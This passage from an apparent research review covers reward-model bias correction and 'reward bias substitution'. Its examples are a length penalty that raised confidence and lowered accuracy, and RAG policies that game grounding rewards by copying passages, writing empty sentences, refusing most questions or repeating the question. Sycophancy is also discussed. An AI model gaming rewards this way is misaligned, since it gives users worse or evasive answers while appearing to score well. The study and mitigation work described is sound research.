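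A policy can also acquire a bias without any reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary fine-tuning on conversations with a warmer tone made five language models about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. Correcting the reward model would not remove sycophancy acquired this way, and best-of-N could only select among the answers the policy generates.

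## How removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting a reward model for one bias can reduce that bias in the policy but cause optimization to strengthen another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. This can happen because the attributes of a response are correlated. For example, hedged answers tend to be longer than blunt ones, so a penalty on length also penalizes hedging, and a policy can shorten its answers by leaving out the words that express doubt.

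Sycophantic responses are also sometimes shorter, so a penalty on length could favour them. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged that they were. Responses that sided with the writer anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. But when the researchers asked the models for a separate yes-or-no verdict, the verdict had no reliable association with length, so the correlation depends on how one measures sycophancy.

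### A length penalty that raised confidence

To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions. Each response's reward was its score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

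| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the probability that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy flipped its answers, did not change significantly.

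The penalty caused these changes, since training without it left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level. Accuracy fell 15 points, much more than the 4-point rise in confidence. MMLU scores held steady, so the policy probably kept most of its knowledge but got worse at producing it in free-form answers.

It's less clear why the penalty had this effect. Lamparth and colleagues favour the explanation that reward models already prefer confident answers, so a policy under pressure to be brief drops its hedges first. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the Skywork series often scored a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong one. But the same preference was present in the runs without a penalty, where confidence did not rise. Another possibility is that short answers leave less room to express doubt and to work towards the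 right answer. Telling the starting model to answer in fewer words would test this. If it became equally overconfident and inaccurate, brevity alone would explain the result, and removing the reward model's bias against hedging would not help much.

The researchers also fixed the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length. In best-of-N tests, the Skywork Llama model had only a weak preference for longer responses on open-ended prompts and almost none on maths problems. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens may therefore have far exceeded the original bias and created one against long answers. If so, the experiment mixes the effects of substitution and overcorrection. A closer test of debiasing would subtract only the length effect estimated by comparing responses to the same prompt.

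The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so it cannot show how common substitution is. Substitution is not inevitable. In the BiasReducer experiments, policies trained on edited scores were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained on the original scores, with no loss of judged quality.

### Three correlated attributes

A simple mathematical case shows how one bias can grow even though the reward model's weight on it never changes. Suppose every response has three attributes: length, confidence and quality. Across the reference policy's responses, each attribute is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three. The correction removes length from the score completely.

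If a score gives attribute k the weight c_k, the exact solution for the optimized policy gives attribute j an average of

(1/β) · Σ_k ρ_jk c_k,

where ρ_jk is the correlation between attributes j and k under the reference policy, and ρ_jj = 1. An attribute therefore rises because of its own weight and because of the weights on everything correlated with it. Removing length changes c₁ from 1 to 0, which gives

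change in confidence = −ρ₁₂/β, change in true reward = −ρ₁₃/β.

In this example, longer responses tend to be less confident (ρ₁₂ = −0.5) and slightly better (ρ₁₃ = 0.3), confidence and quality are uncorrelated, and β = 4. The table gives each attribute's average in standard deviations.

| Attribute | Policy trained on the original score | Policy trained on the corrected score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
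| Length | 0.200 | −0.050 | −0.250 |
| Confidence | 0.125 | 0.250 | +0.125 |
| Quality (the true reward) | 0.325 | 0.250 | −0.075 |

Confidence doubles after the correction, although its weight in the score stays at 1. The length bonus had been limiting confidence because longer responses tended to be less confident. Quality falls because longer responses also tended to be somewhat better, so the bonus had been raising quality. A developer who inspected only the corrected score would find that the length term was gone and the other two weights were unchanged.

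A correction can also strengthen the remaining biases by changing the spread of the scores. Suppose length has a weight of 0.5 and correlations of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. The length term then partly cancels the other two, and removing it raises the variance of the score from 1.25 to 2. The standard deviation grows by 26%. Scaling up the scores has the same effect as lowering β, so the policy responds more strongly to everything left in the score. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after a correction. Rescaling the corrected score to the original spread separates this effect from the one in the table.

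### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original scores and one on the corrected scores. They check whether the true reward rose or fell and whether any unwanted attribute other than the targeted one shifted.

| True reward | Other unwanted attributes stay the same | Another unwanted attribute shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
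| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, the policy improves overall but picks up a side effect that a quality score alone would not reveal. The GRPO experiment counts as harmful substitution when TriviaQA accuracy is used as a proxy for the true reward. This proxy is narrow for a policy trained on general instructions, since users may value a shorter answer for reasons that a trivia test does not measure.

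Overcorrection may happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version would help. But if the attribute carries real information about quality, even a partial correction does harm. A developer can tell which is happening by applying different fractions of the correction and measuring the true reward for each. In the example with three attributes, half the correction lowers the true reward half as much as the full correction does, so no partial version improves on the original score.

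The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward model whose score fell with length among unusually short responses but rose with length around the average. When they fitted the correction to responses of average length, it subtracted credit for length and the true reward fell by 0.10. When they fitted it to unusually short responses, with the same reward model and reference policy, it added credit for length. The true reward then rose by 0.14, because longer responses were better on average in this simulation.

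A weakness of the classification is that it counts any shift in another attribute, whatever its direction. Suppose longer responses are more confident instead of less, so ρ₁₂ = 0.5, with everything else unchanged. Removing the length bonus then lowers confidence by 0.125, which would be welcome in a policy that is too confident. Both biases become weaker, but this still counts as harmful substitution because the true reward falls by 0.075. "Overcorrection" would be a better name for this case, and counting only shifts that make another bias worse would make more sense.

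Measured changes are never exactly zero, so the researchers ignore shifts within the noise. They check each attribute separately and do not adjust for the number of checks. With ten independent attributes and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one would appear to shift about 40% of the time even if nothing had changed. They deliberately chose this approach because they preferred false alarms to missed cases.

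In another respect the definition is too lenient, because it ignores shifts onto attributes that contribute to quality, as length usually does. If a correction for sycophancy made answers much longer, that would not count as substitution unless the developer had also listed length as unwanted.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

The main theorem of Lamparth and colleagues is that no score computed on a fixed test set can prove that a correction succeeded. Accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them can be the same whether the correction is a success, a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection.

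The proof uses the same three attributes and changes only the reference policy, keeping the test set, the reward model, the correction and the true reward fixed. The table shows four reference policies, with β = 4.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | Success |
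| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.125 | +0.125 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.125 | −0.075 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | Overcorrection |

Nothing in the test set depends on the reference policy, so every test score is identical in all four rows. (The published proof has a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the middle two rows, so confidence falls there. With −0.5 it rises, and the proof works equally well, so the theorem survives the objection to the definition.)

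The argument holds only when the test responses come from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they come from that policy, a developer can predict the outcome by weighting them by exp(r/β), as described earlier. But most reward model benchmarks use a fixed set of responses from other sources, and there is some evidence that this matters in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

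A fixed test set can still reveal some side effects, even though a good result on it cannot certify success. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reduced a reward model's style bias by weighting each training pair based on its estimated effect on benchmark performance. Accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench rose by 14.2 points and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but accuracy fell on a subset of the benchmark's safety questions. The researchers traced this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation.

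A second theorem shows that measuring the true reward and every other unwanted attribute in responses from both policies, one trained on the original scores and one on the corrected scores, is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is true almost by definition, because these quantities define the outcomes. The practical difficulty is that someone has to measure the true reward, or a good substitute for it, and decide which attributes to track. Finding no substitution then rules it out only among the tracked attributes.

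Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two reference policies from different model families. They also recommend reporting at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness each time. This takes more work than running a benchmark but much less than dealing with a problem discovered after release.

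*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) shows the value of tracking a second attribute. The researchers used DPO to make a model's answers sound more like speech. In most of the original preference pairs, the chosen answer was the shorter one, so they tried pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 30 characters. The trained model's answers still shrank, to 170 characters, because colloquial answers tend to be brief. A length check the researchers had specified in advance caught this before any human evaluation. Adding a small supervised training term to the loss brought the answers back to 213 characters, within the target range, and kept the spoken style.

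### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing biases in reward models and DPO, and found none that reported enough evidence to certify that its method had passed such a test.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| The true reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The policy improved, but the work did not report other attributes from a stated list | 12 |
| No measurement of how the true reward changed in the policy | 13 |

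The first group is the papers by Singhal, Park, Bu, Huang, Fein and their colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues found the drop for the last two, which introduced score calibration and the length projection, when they re-evaluated those methods. Lamparth and Fein, two of the survey's main researchers, also developed the projection, so they judged their own method by the same standard.

A single bad setting was enough to put a work in the group of five, so five in 30 is not a failure rate. The 12 works with improved policies may include many real successes, and even a success that strengthened another bias leaves the policy better overall, which is what most developers care about. But the survey shows that nobody checked for such side effects. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's responses, for example, so none would have detected the change found in the GRPO experiment.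 Many of them corrected for length, which is especially likely to affect confidence.

### Copying and refusing in retrieval systems

Similar tradeoffs occur with automatic rewards that don't use a model of human preferences. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages found by a search. Developers often reward answers that the passages support, and the easiest way to earn that reward is to copy the passages word for word.

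In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies on word-based measures of the answer that take little compute, and found that a format penalty, a common defence against gaming, made copying worse. In a controlled experiment with six matched random seeds, policies trained with the penalty had a copy rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for policies trained with a different fix, cleaning, on its own. The penalty evidently did not stop the policies from copying almost all the time, but the experiment does not show how much it increased copying over an untreated model, because the comparison group was also treated.

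Policies that copied more also tended to give worse answers. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself. Policies trained with the original pipeline averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. Across twelve retrained policies, the correlation between copying and accuracy was −0.74. An automatic judge of faithfulness would nevertheless rate the copied text highly. Some policies gamed the reward by repeating the question in a separate tagged part of the response, and these kept their accuracy.

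Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give the clearest example of one shortcut replacing another. They rewarded a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for the share of its sentences that a checker marked as supported by the passages. They then tried two defences, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying. A sentence counts as empty if the checker would accept it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Exact match measures whether the response contains the expected answers.

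| Training | Text copied (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The copy penalty reduced copying from 72.8% to 11.8%. But the model now declined almost two thirds of the questions and filled its answers with empty sentences, and exact match fell further. This happened because the reward gives full credit to any sentence that the checker cannot reject. Once copying was penalized, the next easiest way to earn that credit was to say nothing of substance.

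With the KL penalty, refusals and empty sentences rose somewhat, but exact match was 14 points higher than with plain GRPO, though still lower than the untrained model's. Exact match was probably higher than with plain GRPO because the policy stayed closer to the starting model in every respect.

Pham and colleagues propose changing what earns the reward instead of adding penalties. In their method, authored-sentence credit, a sentence earns credit only if it is not copied, not empty, and supported by the passages. Training then compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences sampled for the same question. A copied or empty sentence earns zero, the lowest possible credit, so training never makes it more likely. Plain GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same update, so it reinforced copied sentences almost as often as well-supported original ones.

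The researchers tested this on four models and five collections of questions. In the median case, the share of the model's own sentences that lacked support fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. None of the 20 combinations showed more copying, empty sentences or refusals, or shorter answers, beyond the margins the researchers had set. Despite the better grounding, two language models that judged whole answers rated them about equal to those of the untrained models. The method requires a developer to know the main shortcuts beforehand and to have a reward that can be split by sentence. It would be harder to apply to overconfidence and flattery, which often depend on the whole response.
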